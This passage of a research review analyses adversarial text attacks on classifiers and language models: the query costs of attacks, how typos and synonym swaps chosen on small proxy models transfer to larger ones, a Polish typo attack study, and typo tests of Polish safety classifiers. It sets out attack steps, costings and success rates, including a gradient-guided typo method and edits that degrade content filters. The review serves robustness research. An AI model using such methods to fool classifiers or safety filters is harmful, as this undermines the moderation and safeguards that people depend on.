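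*Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert, 2025) combines BinarySelect with deletion to rank words. One version finds the most important sentence and then tests the words in it one by one. Against DistilBERT on IMDB, it needed 362 queries with a success rate of 98%, which is 15% fewer queries than plain deletion, which needed 425 with a success rate of 99%. The paper's headline saving of about 26% is relative to BinarySelect's 484 queries. Against Llama 3, the newest model tested, the best combination saved only 15 of 430 queries. Better ways of ranking words on the target are therefore reaching the same limit as Explain2Attack.

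All these attacks need the target's confidence scores. *PivotAttack* works with labels alone by looking for a small group of words that together keep the label from changing. It reports a higher success rate with fewer queries than earlier label-only attacks, including on large language models.

### What an attack costs in money

An attacker who uses a proxy to choose both the words and the edits only needs to query the target for the final test. That takes one query for the edited text, plus one for the original if the attacker wants to compare them. *SEP-Attack* (2026), which also takes this transfer-based approach, points out that the many queries needed to search on the target are hard to make in real applications.

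In 2022, Li and Yang estimated that one successful attack on a commercial text classifier cost $0.50 to $1. They assumed 1,000 queries at Google's prices, each 500 characters long, which is less than half the length of an IMDB review.

Valdes Gonzalez reports that, at January 2026 prices, labelling a million film reviews costs $1,175 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and $33 with RoBERTa. One query to Claude therefore costs about 0.12 cents. The table gives a newer estimate, which is this price multiplied by the query counts measured on BERT. The particle swarm count comes from Maheshwary and colleagues.

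| Attack on 1,000 film reviews | Queries per review | Cost of queries |
|---|---|---|
| Particle swarm | 81,351 | $95,600 |
| TextFooler, as run for *Explain2Attack* | 980.5 | $1,152 |
| Explain2Attack | 873.5 | $1,026 |
| TextFooler, as run for *BufferSearch* | 693.8 | $815 |
| BufferSearch | 501.6 | $589 |
| Edits prepared on a proxy | 2 | $2.35 |

The method in the last row also needs a proxy. Scoring every word of a 215-word review by deletion takes 216 runs, which comes to about $7 for 1,000 reviews at the RoBERTa price. Testing candidate edits on the proxy would add to this, but one run costs about a thirty-sixth as much as a query to Claude. Fine-tuning the proxy takes about an hour on one processor, for which $5 is a generous guess. The total is about $15 if the attacker already has labelled training texts and edits the top-ranked words by a fixed rule.

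The estimate assumes that every query costs as much as an unedited review, with no discounts for bulk use or repeated text. It also assumes a large model would need as many queries as BERT did. This last assumption is the weakest, because the attacks in the middle rows depend on confidence scores, which commercial models often don't return in usable form. Prices may also have changed since January, although a cheaper model would lower all the query costs in proportion.

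Even large errors in these figures would hardly close the cost gap. TextFooler flipped about 87% of the reviews that BERT had classified correctly, so each flipped label would cost roughly $1.32. At 1.5 cents per review, edits prepared on a proxy are cheaper per flipped label if they work on slightly more than 1% of the reviews. This comparison applies to an attacker who wants many wrong labels and doesn't care which texts they come from. A spammer who needs to get one particular message through a filter would probably pay the extra dollar for a search that can keep trying different edits.

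## When edits chosen on a small model work on a larger one

Preparing edits on a proxy model takes so few resources that it can be worthwhile even if the edits rarely work on the target. Their success rate depends on which decisions the attacker bases on the proxy and how similar the two models are.

### Three ways to use a proxy

An attacker can use the proxy to rank the words and then test replacements on the target. Explain2Attack works this way, which is why it saves few queries. The two models only have to agree roughly on which words matter, because if changing a top-ranked word has no effect on the target, the attack moves on to the next one. In *Iron Sharpens Iron* (2025), an attack on a detector of machine-written text succeeded 96% to 97% of the time with three different combinations of proxy and training data, using 63 to 66 queries per text. But Hossam and colleagues found that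 the proxy's architecture did affect their success rate, and they left the reasons to future work.

The attacker can also rank words with the proxy and edit the top ones by a fixed rule, without feedback from the target, as Chrabąszcz and colleagues did with Polish classifiers. This works only if both models depend on the same words and the edits also disrupt the target's processing of those words.

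The attacker can also run the whole search on the proxy and send the finished text to the target unchanged. This works best if the two models react alike to particular edits. For example, the proxy's label may flip when "drab" replaces "dull" but not when "boring" does. That helps the attacker only if "drab" also misleads the target. A long search can even be a disadvantage, because it may find an edit that works only because of an accident in the proxy's training. The models don't need to share training data, though. *Q-FAKER* (2025) uses a proxy trained on the same task as the target but on a different dataset.

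Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, measured what models have to share for finished edits to transfer. They chose synonym swaps on one classifier and tested them on others, with 63 classifiers in all. Their baseline was transfer between two copies of the same model that started training from different random values. They then changed one property at a time. For news articles attacked with PWWS, the share of edits that transferred fell by this much:

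| Difference between the two models | Fall in transfer, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Tokens: characters, pieces of words or whole words | 29 |
| Architecture | 20 |
| Type of word vectors | 9 |
| Number of layers | 7 |

With another attack the order was the same, but the falls were only 1 to 3 points.

Transfer also worked better in one direction. Of the edits that fooled models of the BERT family, 36% also fooled an older type of network called an LSTM, while 19% of the edits that fooled the LSTM also fooled BERT-family models. *SEEM* (2025), which edits the descriptions of software tools to influence which tool a language model picks, similarly reports that texts made on larger models transferred to smaller ones more easily than the reverse. An attacker who uses a small proxy against a larger model therefore needs edits to transfer in the harder direction.

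### Typos chosen on Mistral-7B

The most direct test of typos comes from Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors*. All the models they tested are now old. Their attack looks for typos in a question $Q$ that make the model more likely to give a stock reply $T$, "Sorry, I'm unable to answer the question." It does this by lowering the loss

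$$\mathcal{L}(T \mid Q_{\text{adv}}) = -\log p(T \mid Q_{\text{adv}}).$$

The same reply works for any question, so the attack doesn't need a plausible wrong answer for each one. It has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss and keep the words with the largest gradients.
2. Pick one of these words and one of its letters at random, and make a typo there: a neighbouring key, a doubled letter, a missing letter or an extra space. Repeat this to get a batch of edited questions.
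3. Run the model on each and keep the one with the lowest loss.
4. Start again from that question until it has the desired number of edits.

Gan and colleagues then measured how many questions the model still answered correctly, whatever form its wrong answers took. They used three standard test sets: GSM8K (school maths problems), BBH (varied reasoning tasks) and MMLU (exam questions in many subjects). After choosing the typos on Mistral-7B, they gave the same edited questions to larger models. With eight edits per question, the results on GSM8K were:

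| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B (used to choose the edits) | 43.7% | 19.2% | 56% |
| Vicuna-13B | 33.4% | 24.3% | 27% |
| Vicuna-33B | 38.2% | 22.5% | 41% |
| Mixtral-8×7B | 68.5% | 53.4% | 22% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 72% | 58% | 19% |
| GPT-4 | 88% | 81% | 8% |

GPT-4 lost the least accuracy, but Vicuna-33B lost more than Vicuna-13B, so larger models weren't always more robust. Gan and colleagues conclude that typos have a negligible influence on a model that understands text about as well as people do. But they tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on only 100 questions from each set, and GPT-4's errors rose by just seven, from 12 to 19. ChatGPT's rose by 14, from 28 to 42, but the proportional increase was similar, with both models making about one and a half times as many mistakes as before.

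For some of the other models, they also tried random typos in random words. These are average accuracies over the three test sets, with four edits:

| Model | No typos | Random typos | Chosen typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 50.1% | 47.5% | 38.2% |
| Vicuna-33B | 49.8% | 49.2% | 40.1% |

Choosing the typos on Mistral-7B cost Mistral-7B itself 9.3 points more than random typos did, and it cost Vicuna-33B 9.1 points more. So almost the whole advantage carried over to a model more than four times as large. (The paper gives two different sets of MMLU scores for Mistral-7B, so the match may be less close than it looks.)

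Comparing the attack with random typos doesn't isolate the effect of the word ranking. The attack picked its words by gradient and also kept the most damaging typo from each batch, while the random typos weren't selected in either way. Separating the two effects would require putting random typos into the top-ranked words, or the most damaging typos into random words.

Some of the edits may also have changed the question. Extra spaces were the most common type of edit, and in one maths problem "jerky" became "jer kg". In the maths problems, the attack edited words such as "two", "each" and "total" unusually often. Its rules exclude doubled digits but include nothing about other errors in numbers. Gan and colleagues considered the edits hard to notice because the edited questions shared most of their tokens with the originals, but asking people would give stronger evidence.

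They released the edited questions as a benchmark called R²ATA. Anyone can use it to test how a new model handles finished edits chosen by a proxy, without running the attack.

### Word swaps sent to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

The best-known test of replaced words is part of *DecodingTrust* (2023), a broad evaluation of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It uses an older benchmark, AdvGLUE, with edits chosen on models like BERT, and adds a new one, AdvGLUE++, with edits chosen on three open generative models: Alpaca-7B, Vicuna-13B and StableVicuna-13B. For AdvGLUE++, *DecodingTrust* adapted five attacks, including TextFooler and BERT-Attack, to use the probabilities these three models give each candidate label. One of the five attacks makes typos, and the others mostly replace words.

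The tasks are judging film reviews, spotting duplicate questions and several kinds of inference between sentences. Average accuracy was:

| Texts | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 79.1% | 87.6% |
| AdvGLUE, edits chosen on models like BERT | 67.4% | 78.2% |
| AdvGLUE++, chosen on StableVicuna-13B | 59.7% | 63.3% |
| AdvGLUE++, chosen on Vicuna-13B | 50.4% | 59.0% |
| AdvGLUE++, chosen on Alpaca-7B | 49.2% | 55.6% |

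A generative proxy appears to find much better edits for a generative target than BERT does, but invalid texts in AdvGLUE++ may account for some of the difference. People checked the AdvGLUE texts and removed invalid ones. The section that introduces AdvGLUE++ mentions no such check, and the results for individual tasks suggest that AdvGLUE++ needed one.

With edits chosen on Alpaca-7B, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 87.4% to 77.2% on film reviews and from 91.9% to 23.1% on duplicate questions. The duplicate-question task has yes-or-no answers, so edits that merely confused GPT-4 should have pushed its accuracy towards 50%, the score expected from random guessing. Instead, GPT-4 usually gave the answer that the benchmark counts as wrong, most likely because the edits changed the right answer. Two identical questions are no longer duplicates if an edit replaces a word in one of them with a word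 that has a different meaning.

GPT-3.5's results fit this explanation. It scored 64.9% on the edited film reviews, much worse than GPT-4, and 24.6% on the duplicate questions, about the same as GPT-4. A better model should resist misleading edits better, but it has no advantage if the answer key is wrong. The film reviews are therefore the more trustworthy part of AdvGLUE++, and on them the edits transferred only modestly, with GPT-4 losing between 3 and 10 points depending on the proxy. One edit that worked on GPT-4 in the older benchmark only changed "experienced" to "skilled".

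Small classifiers can also serve as proxies for generative models. *SEP-Attack* chooses synonym swaps using four of them at once, including RoBERTa. It flipped 64% to 73% of the correct labels that Llama 3 8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5 gave to Yelp reviews, and 32% to 42% of those they gave to news articles. Two older methods of the same type flipped 9% to 22%.

These rates count a text as flipped if any of ten edited versions works, so an attacker who can submit a text only once should expect a lower rate.

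The method also prefers edited texts whose close variants fool the proxies too, because an edit that works only in one exact form may exploit a quirk of the proxies and is unlikely to work on other models. This preference made almost no difference. Against BERT on news articles, it raised the success rate from 58.4% to 58.8%.

### Are newer models less vulnerable?

The recent tests measure whether models have become better at reading text with typos. They don't settle whether edits chosen on a proxy model still transfer to larger ones, because the typos they use are random or human-like.

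GPT-5.4, which has since been superseded, was not clearly more robust to typos than GPT-4o. Zhu and colleagues found that keyboard errors in 10% of the words lowered GPT-4o's score by 8.0 points and GPT-5.4's by 9.3. Swapped letters lowered the scores by 6.0 and 5.0 points, respectively. They used only 100 questions from each of four test sets, so differences this small could be due to chance.

Part of the loss comes from edits that change the problem itself, not from how well a model reads. Swapping letters lowered GPT-5.4's score on the maths problems by 15 points, and by 23 with extended reasoning. Swapping the digits of 15 gives 51, and no reader could recover the original number. Of the problems they had previously solved, the open models in the study got 77% wrong when typos hit a number, compared with 33% when typos hit only other words. Some of the answers marked wrong may be correct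 for the edited problem.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, avoid this problem by leaving numbers alone. They made human-like typos, based on keyboard layouts and typing habits, and tested 18 open models. With a typo rate of 10%, the models trained to follow instructions lost the following shares of their average score across tasks and languages:

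| Family | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (1, 4 and 12 billion parameters) | 9.9% | 5.7% | 3.7% |
| OLMo 2 (1, 7 and 13 billion) | 9.5% | 7.9% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3 (1.7, 4 and 8 billion) | 5.7% | 8.2% | 5.7% |

Larger models did better in two of the three families. In English the losses were small, at 3.0% for OLMo and 5.6% for Qwen, while Gemma's score rose by 2.0%. On 60 harder maths competition problems, the largest Qwen model again held up better than the smaller ones but still lost accuracy at higher typo rates.

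Across model families, though, size is a poor predictor of resistance to typos. *LANTERN* (2026) found no consistent link between the two. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 models on sorting user requests by purpose. With typos, scores fell by only 1.3 points for Qwen2.5-7B, 6.9 for Llama 3.1 8B, and 11.7 for Qwen2-7B, which was the most accurate on clean text. These figures come from 500 requests with one random set of typos, but the spread is too wide to be mostly chance.

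Reasoning before answering does not clearly help either. In the 41-model test, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, lost 25.9 points. Keyboard errors also lowered GPT-5.4's score more when it used extended reasoning, but this is weak evidence because each mode was tested on only 400 questions. By contrast, *Brittlebench* (2026) found the largest absolute losses in GPT-5 with its reasoning set to a minimum. The best evidence that reasoning helps comes from computer code. In *TREAT* (2025), changes that left a program's behaviour intact lowered the full DeepSeek-R1's score by 2.8% and that of DeepSeek-V3, which answers directly, by 28.3%. Misleading comments in a program differ from typos in a sentence, so this result may not carry over.

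The improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 hasn't clearly continued. Larger models in the same family often handle typos better, but GPT-5.4 still made twice as many errors with keyboard typos as without them. None of these tests measured how GPT-5.4 responds to typos chosen as carefully as those of Gan and colleagues.

### Why do edits transfer at all?

Edits may carry over because models learn from similar text, and so come to depend on the same words and handle the same odd fragments poorly. A simpler explanation is that the proxy only steers the edits away from words like "the" and "of", and that damaging any content word would work. In that case, an attacker could skip the proxy and misspell nouns at random.

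The results for Vicuna-33B are hard to reconcile with the simpler explanation, that typos in any content words would work equally well. Two typos chosen on Mistral-7B lowered Vicuna-33B's score by 5.8 points on average. About half the words in ordinary English text are content words, so four random typos should hit about two of them and lower the score by about as much, but they lowered it by only 0.6. It must therefore matter which content words the typos hit, or which typos they are. Without a control that separates these two factors, it is impossible to tell how much each contributed.

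Zhu and colleagues provide evidence that it matters which words are edited. They took maths problems that contained an added, irrelevant sentence and swapped letters either in the part needed for the solution or in an irrelevant part of the same length. Edits to the relevant part lowered the scores of four open models by 21.0 points on average, compared with 2.5 for the irrelevant part. Irrelevant sentences also contain many nouns and verbs, so content words are not interchangeable as targets.

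But this kind of shared sensitivity comes from the task. Any model that solves the problem has to use the same facts, so a word ranking should transfer fairly well between models that are good at the task. A person could also mark those facts by reading carefully, without a proxy, so the ranking should give an attacker little extra help.

Some evidence also suggests that the kind of typo matters. In a test of only 100 maths problems, Llama 3.3 70B solved 95% with clean text, 91% with simulated scanning errors and 79% with swapped letters, even though the scanning errors broke more words into pieces than the swaps did. Zhu and colleagues think the scanning errors produce pieces that the model has often seen. If so, models trained on similar text may struggle with the same unfamiliar pieces, at least when their tokenizers split the typos similarly.

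Word swaps can work across models because the models share training data. Yuan and colleagues found single swaps that fooled all 63 of their classifiers, such as changing "cut" to "contract" in an article about NASA's budget. They trace such swaps to biases in the training set that all the classifiers shared. A large model that gets its instructions in a prompt may never have learned those biases, so some weaknesses of a fine-tuned proxy may not carry over to it.

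An edit can also "transfer" because it changes the right answer, as probably happened with the duplicate questions in AdvGLUE++. Such edits work on every competent model, and they look more successful the more capable the target is. A fair test would first have people confirm that each edit leaves the right answer unchanged. It would then test the large model on the same kinds of edits to the proxy's top-ranked words, to random content words and to words a person picked as important.

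## The Polish experiment with a small classifier and three larger models

Chrabąszcz and colleagues ran their four-step attack only on Polish texts, without feedback from the large models. They expected models to be weaker in Polish because safety training relies mainly on English and other languages with plenty of data.

### Five tasks and three candidate proxies

The study uses five Polish text datasets, mostly from the KLEJ benchmark. The candidate proxies were PolBERT, HerBERT and Polish RoBERTa, all BERT-based models trained on Polish. The table gives each model's accuracy on unedited texts after fine-tuning.

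| Texts | Labels | Test texts | PolBERT | HerBERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract clauses | unfair or acceptable | 3,453 | 84.3% | 85.1% | 84.8% |
| Product reviews from the shop Allegro | 1 to 5 | 1,006 | 58.0% | 65.3% | 62.4% |
| Tweets | cyberbullying or harmless | 1,000 | 89.3% | 86.6% | 88.7% |
| In-domain reviews (hotels, medicine) | sentiment | 722 | 85.6% | 89.2% | 88.6% |
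| Out-of-domain reviews (products, university) | sentiment | 494 | 67.8% | 71.1% | 71.5% |

The proxies learned sentiment only from reviews of hotels and medicine, so the last row shows how they cope with unfamiliar subjects.

HerBERT's 86.6% accuracy on tweets is misleading because its training failed and it gave every tweet the same label. That label, presumably "harmless", is therefore correct for 866 of the 1,000 tweets, and a model can score 86.6% by always assigning it.

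Chrabąszcz and colleagues write that they chose RoBERTa as the final proxy because it performed best on all datasets. In their own results, however, it had the highest accuracy only on out-of-domain reviews, and HerBERT beat it by three points on product reviews. RoBERTa was still a sensible choice, since HerBERT couldn't classify the tweets and PolBERT was less accurate on the other four tasks.

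### Ten kinds of edit

Six of the edits would work in almost any alphabet: keyboard errors, scanning errors, and random insertions, deletions, substitutions and swaps. A seventh splits a word with a space. The other three depend on the language:

- **Missing accents.** Polish has nine letters beyond the basic Latin alphabet, as *Cross-Family Speculative Decoding for Polish Language Models on Apple Silicon* (2026) notes, and people often type the plain letter instead. This can produce another word: "kąt" (angle) becomes "kat" (executioner).
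- **Spelling mistakes.** Polish has pairs of spellings that sound alike, such as "rz" and "ż". Confusing them turns "morze" (sea) into "może" (maybe).
- **Related words.** Replacements come from Słowosieć, the Polish counterpart of WordNet. They include synonyms, but also broader terms and names of parts, which can change the meaning.

For edits to characters, a rule limits the number of changes $k$ in a word of $\ell$ letters:

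$$1 \leq k \leq \min(0.15\,\ell,\ 4)$$

The formula must involve some rounding, because for a five-letter word the upper limit is 0.75, which is less than 1. If the program rounded down, no word shorter than 14 letters could get more than one change. Yet five of the printed examples have two:

| Word | Edited version | Letters | 15% of length | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| polecam (I recommend) | poleFXm | 7 | 1.05 | 2 keyboard errors |
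| właściwy (competent, of a court) | włściy | 8 | 1.20 | 2 deletions |
| marzenie (dream) | mqarzenJie | 8 | 1.20 | 2 insertions |
| jesteście (you are) | jesteśwZe | 9 | 1.35 | 2 substitutions |
| zapoznałem (I read) | zapzonałme | 10 | 1.50 | 2 swaps |

All five examples fit the 15% rule if the program rounds up, which allows two changes in words of 7 to 13 letters. The rule is then looser than "15%" suggests, because two letters out of seven is 29%, and each swap moves two letters.

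Chrabąszcz and colleagues write that the limit keeps edited words easy to understand, but they didn't test this with readers. A Polish reader could probably work out "nie poleFXm" ("I don't recommend") from the context, but a short tweet with ten damaged words may have little context left.

### Which ranking method did best?

They compared six attribution methods on the small classifiers. Four of them are SHAP, plain gradients, integrated gradients and attention rollout. SmoothGrad averages gradients over several slightly altered copies of the input, and attention gradient rollout combines attention weights with gradients. For each method they damaged between one and ten words and counted the label flips. The table averages their results over datasets, edits and numbers of words:

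| Method | PolBERT | HerBERT (no tweets) | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 10.6% | 8.8% | 12.6% |
| Attention gradient rollout | 12.8% | 8.0% | 10.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 8.8% | 6.8% | 10.8% |
| Attention rollout | 8.6% | 7.0% | 8.0% |
| SmoothGrad | 6.0% | 5.5% | 6.6% |
| Plain gradients | 6.2% | 5.3% | 6.4% |

SHAP was the best method for RoBERTa, which later served as the proxy. For PolBERT, attention gradient rollout did better than SHAP, with 28% against 22% on product reviews. Across all three classifiers, the two methods were nearly tied, so the study gives no general reason to prefer SHAP.

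The random-word control is in this part of the study. Chrabąszcz and colleagues plotted its results in graphs and describe plain gradients and SmoothGrad as very similar to picking words at random. That makes the gradient figures a rough substitute for the control. These are RoBERTa's label flips from keyboard errors:

| Words damaged | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 5.3% | 12.7% | 16.8% | 24.9% |
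| Plain gradients | 2.9% | 6.2% | 8.4% | 13.5% |

Choosing words with SHAP roughly doubled the success rate. Damaging the three or four words SHAP ranked highest did about as much harm as damaging ten words chosen by gradients. The gain was much larger than Yoo and colleagues measured for most synonym attacks, perhaps because the attacker here gets a fixed number of words and can't keep trying others.

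### Results on the larger models

The targets were Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and the first version of Bielik, a 7-billion-parameter model made for Polish. Newer models have replaced all three. Each model received an instruction without examples, once with the original text and once with an edited version. The edits changed words selected using RoBERTa and SHAP.

The table shows the average attack success rate over all ten edits and all numbers of words, with accuracy before any edit in brackets:

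| Texts | RoBERTa (the proxy) | Mistral | Llama | Bielik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract clauses | 15% (85%) | 4.9% (54%) | 29.8% (45%) | 23.7% (54%) |
| Product reviews | 25% (62%) | 13.3% (49%) | 27.4% (47%) | 15.7% (50%) |
| Tweets | 3% (89%) | 20.9% (82%) | 11.8% (87%) | 33.4% (65%) |
| In-domain reviews | 6% (89%) | 2.3% (68%) | 3.0% (69%) | 25.0% (40%) |
| Out-of-domain reviews | 14% (72%) | 5.6% (66%) | 10.2% (67%) | 34.5% (33%) |

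Results also varied a lot with the kind of edit. On in-domain reviews, Mistral's rate ran from 0.3% for missing accents to 3.2% for random insertions and substitutions. On tweets it reached 36.8%, with scanning errors. Llama's highest rate was 35.4%, for insertions in product reviews, and Bielik's was 48.8%, for scanning errors in tweets. Averaged over the five datasets, the edits compare as follows:

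| Edit | Mistral | Llama | Bielik |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning errors | 15.2% | 22.0% | 33.6% |
| Random substitutions | 14.4% | 20.2% | 33.1% |
| Keyboard errors | 14.0% | 20.3% | 33.3% |
| Random insertions | 12.7% | 20.4% | 31.2% |
| Swapped letters | 10.2% | 18.1% | 29.4% |
| Splitting with a space | 9.8% | 15.4% | 27.8% |
| Random deletions | 9.1% | 18.1% | 28.0% |
| Related words | 4.6% | 12.1% | 21.0% |
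| Spelling mistakes | 2.5% | 10.2% | 15.0% |
| Missing accents | 1.4% | 7.4% | 11.9% |

The types of edit rank in almost the same order for all three models. Edits that put a wrong character into a word do the most damage, and mistakes that Polish people actually make do the least. Chrabąszcz and colleagues conclude that Mistral handles accents and spelling mistakes well, which may be true, since such errors are common online. But these edits can't change an important word that lacks the accents or confusable letters they target. The edited text is then partly or wholly the same as the original, which lowers the rate whatever the model does.

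Some of the flips on product reviews are trivial. In one example of a successful attack, the review reads "poor quality, typical fake, I do not recommend". A scanning error changed "słaba" (poor) to "sła6a", and the predicted rating went from 1 to 2.

### Low accuracy and unstable answers

Llama classified 45% of the contract clauses correctly, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing at random between the two labels. Random guessing would also give an attack success rate of 50% without any edits, because half of the initially correct answers would be wrong on a second guess.

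So a high flip rate can mean that the model was already close to guessing. Removing accents helps test this because it changes the text so little. On contract clauses, it flipped 21.9% of Llama's right answers but only 4% of RoBERTa's. On in-domain reviews, where Llama was right 69% of the time, it flipped 0.4% of Llama's right answers. Llama was probably close to guessing on the clauses, so that almost any change could flip its answer, though it might instead depend on accents in legal Polish. Bielik had the lowest accuracy on three of the five tasks and the highest flip rate on the same three.

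An easy control for this would be to send the unedited text several times and count how often a right answer turns wrong. If the model's settings remove all randomness, the answers won't vary, so one could instead make a meaningless change, such as adding a line break. Chrabąszcz and colleagues report neither test.

The paper also doesn't report accuracy after the edits. Llama classified about 1,554 clauses correctly, and the most damaging edit changed about 524 of those answers to wrong ones. If the same edit also corrected 28% of its 1,899 wrong answers, its accuracy would have stayed about the same.

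The sentiment results for Mistral and Llama are more trustworthy, because both models could do the task reasonably well, and the rates are far lower. Even the most damaging edit flipped only about 16 of the 491 in-domain reviews that Mistral had classified correctly.

### What happened to the tweets

The larger models did much worse than the proxy on the tweets. Mistral classified about 820 of the 1,000 correctly, and scanning errors flipped 36.8% of those, or roughly 302. If only 134 tweets in the set are cyberbullying, at least 168 of the flips must have been from harmless to harmful. The same calculation for Bielik gives at least 183 of 317. In the printed example, a tweet telling people that together they are strong was classified as cyberbullying after two letters changed.

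That is a failure, but it would not help an attacker get abuse past a filter. Measuring how often the edits hid cyberbullying would require counting the flips separately for each label.

RoBERTa, the proxy, lost only 3% of its right answers on the same task, so the edits can't have worked on Mistral by exploiting a weakness they had already exploited in RoBERTa. Perhaps a prompted model treats garbled text as a sign of hostility, while the fine-tuned classifier learned that most tweets are harmless and defaults to that label.

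On the other four tasks, Mistral lost a smaller share of its right answers than the proxy did.

### The 5% threshold

Chrabąszcz and colleagues call a model non-robust to an edit if the edit flips more than 5% of its correct answers. They describe the threshold as their own choice and suggest that developers use such thresholds as an automatic check. By this standard, Bielik fails all 50 combinations of dataset and edit, Llama fails 39 and Mistral 28.

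A fixed threshold makes sense for comparing versions of one model on one test, but it has problems as a measure of vulnerability. The rate rises with the number of damaged words, so the verdict depends on how many words the tester chooses to damage. The coin from the earlier example would fail every time. Llama fails on keyboard errors in in-domain reviews with a rate of 5.1%, which is only about half a review above the 5% threshold.

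### What the experiment leaves open

The experiment has no random-word control for the three large models. Choosing words by SHAP clearly beat random choice on RoBERTa, but the SHAP scores measure word importance for RoBERTa itself. Mistral might have done just as badly with errors in ten random words. The results therefore show that damaged words can change these models' answers, but not that choosing the words with a proxy made the edits more effective. Running the same edits on random words would have taken no more computation than the main experiment.

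The paper lists several limitations of its own:

- The scores may not reflect how the proxy really reaches its answer, or may reflect accidents of its training.
- Scores computed on the target itself could pick different and more damaging words.
- The edits follow simple rules, so attacks that search for the worst edit could do more harm.
- Damage to key words may leave parts of a text unintelligible to people, in which case a wrong answer says little about the model.

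The last one is the most serious for the headline rates, because the most effective edits also distort words the most. The authors also infer a risk of harmful output from the label flips, which is a separate argument.

### Is Polish a weak spot?

Chrabąszcz and colleagues describe Polish as a low-resource language and present their results as evidence of the models' weaknesses in it. But they tested no other language, so the study doesn't show that the same models would have done better in English.

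Work on other languages gives mixed answers. Zhao and colleagues didn't include Polish in their typo test. With human-like typos in 10% of the words, three families of models lost the following shares of their average score:

| Language | Gemma | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −2.0% (a gain) | 5.6% | 3.0% |
| German | 1.5% | 4.0% | 6.4% |
| French | 2.8% | 3.3% | 6.3% |
| Russian | 11.9% | 4.7% | 15.8% |
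| Hindi | 9.4% | 10.0% | 8.6% |
| Bengali | 10.6% | 17.5% | 5.9% |

They conclude that models do best in English and other languages that have plenty of data and use the Latin alphabet. Qwen, however, did worse in English than in German, French and Russian. The mix of tasks also differs between languages, so small differences in results mean little. Polish is related to Russian but uses the Latin alphabet like German, and the table doesn't show which of the two its results would be closer to.

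Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi (2025), in *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data*, found the opposite for English. They collected real typos from Wikipedia's edit history and inserted them into texts in six languages. When judging whether one sentence follows from another, a small model lost 10.6 points in English and 3.0 to 8.1 in the other languages. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, lost 5.3 points in English and 3.4 to 5.1 in the others.

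Their explanation is that the English typos hit more important words. The English texts had 4,475 damaged verbs, compared with 2,200 to 2,500 in German, French and Spanish. English also had somewhat more typos overall than most of the other languages. A fair comparison would need translations of the same texts, with the same kinds of error in matching words. (These models were fine-tuned for each task, unlike those of Zhao and colleagues, which may account for some of the disagreement.)

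Safety training is not always weaker outside English. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) tested 61 model configurations with harmful requests in ten languages, and 22 of the configurations were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages.

### Errors that belong to one language

The kind of error may matter more than the language. Mibayashi and Ohshima (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors*, tested eleven models on 384 Japanese questions. People type Japanese in Latin letters, and software converts these into Japanese characters. Swapping two keys in "sanka" (participation) gives "sanak", which the software converts into a meaningless string. Swapping keys or hitting the wrong ones consistently lowered accuracy. Choosing the wrong word with the same sound, such as "oxidation" (also "sanka") instead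 of "participation", had relatively little effect.

This resembles the Polish result, where confusing "rz" and "ż" did much less damage than hitting the wrong key. In both languages, the less damaging mistakes are common ones that don't change how the word sounds. They can also occur only in some words, so the objection that the texts barely change applies here too.

Models seem to handle familiar errors better. Zhao and colleagues compared their human-like typos with random ones on a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model. When 40% of the words had errors, the model scored 42.7 on school maths with human-like typos and 26.0 with random ones. On the other four tasks the gap was under five points. Several of the Polish edits, such as a capital "J" in the middle of "marzenie", are nothing like human typing, so the edits' success rates probably overstate the effect of ordinary typos.

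The evidence on accents is hard to compare across languages. *On the Effectiveness and Limitations of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that replacing the Danish letters æ, ø and å with "ae", "oe" and "aa" generally made it harder for models to detect offensive posts when such posts were rare. Gemma's average F1 score fell from 0.486 to 0.258, although the two conditions also allowed answers of different lengths. The paper links the losses to tokenization, because words with these letters split into more pieces than others. But splitting alone can't explain the result, since this difference was smallest for Gemma, which had the largest drop, and greatest for Mistral.

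The large losses that Altıntaş and colleagues found with accents can't be used to estimate losses in Polish either, because they come partly from adding marks to Chinese and Farsi texts that normally have none (losses of 49% and 41%), while Polish users tend to leave marks out.

### Polish safety classifiers

In *PL-Guard*, the Polish researchers Krasnodębska, Seweryn and colleagues (2025) later tested a task closer to safety, in which a classifier judges whether a text is harmful. They built a test set of 900 human-labelled requests and answers, 200 of them safe. Citing the study by Chrabąszcz and colleagues, they also made a version with 1 to 20 random errors in each text, but they didn't rank the words by importance.

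The table gives F1 scores for telling safe from unsafe texts. A classifier that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.438.

| Classifier | Original texts | Damaged texts |
|---|---|---|
| HerBERT, trained on hand-labelled Polish data | 0.927 | 0.913 |
| HerBERT, with added translated data | 0.935 | 0.879 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 0.924 | 0.882 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B, with added translated data | 0.938 | 0.814 |
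| Llama-PLLuM-8B, with added translated data | 0.929 | 0.748 |
| GPT-4o-mini, given definitions | 0.859 | 0.803 |
| GPT-4.1, given one example per category | 0.841 | 0.542 |

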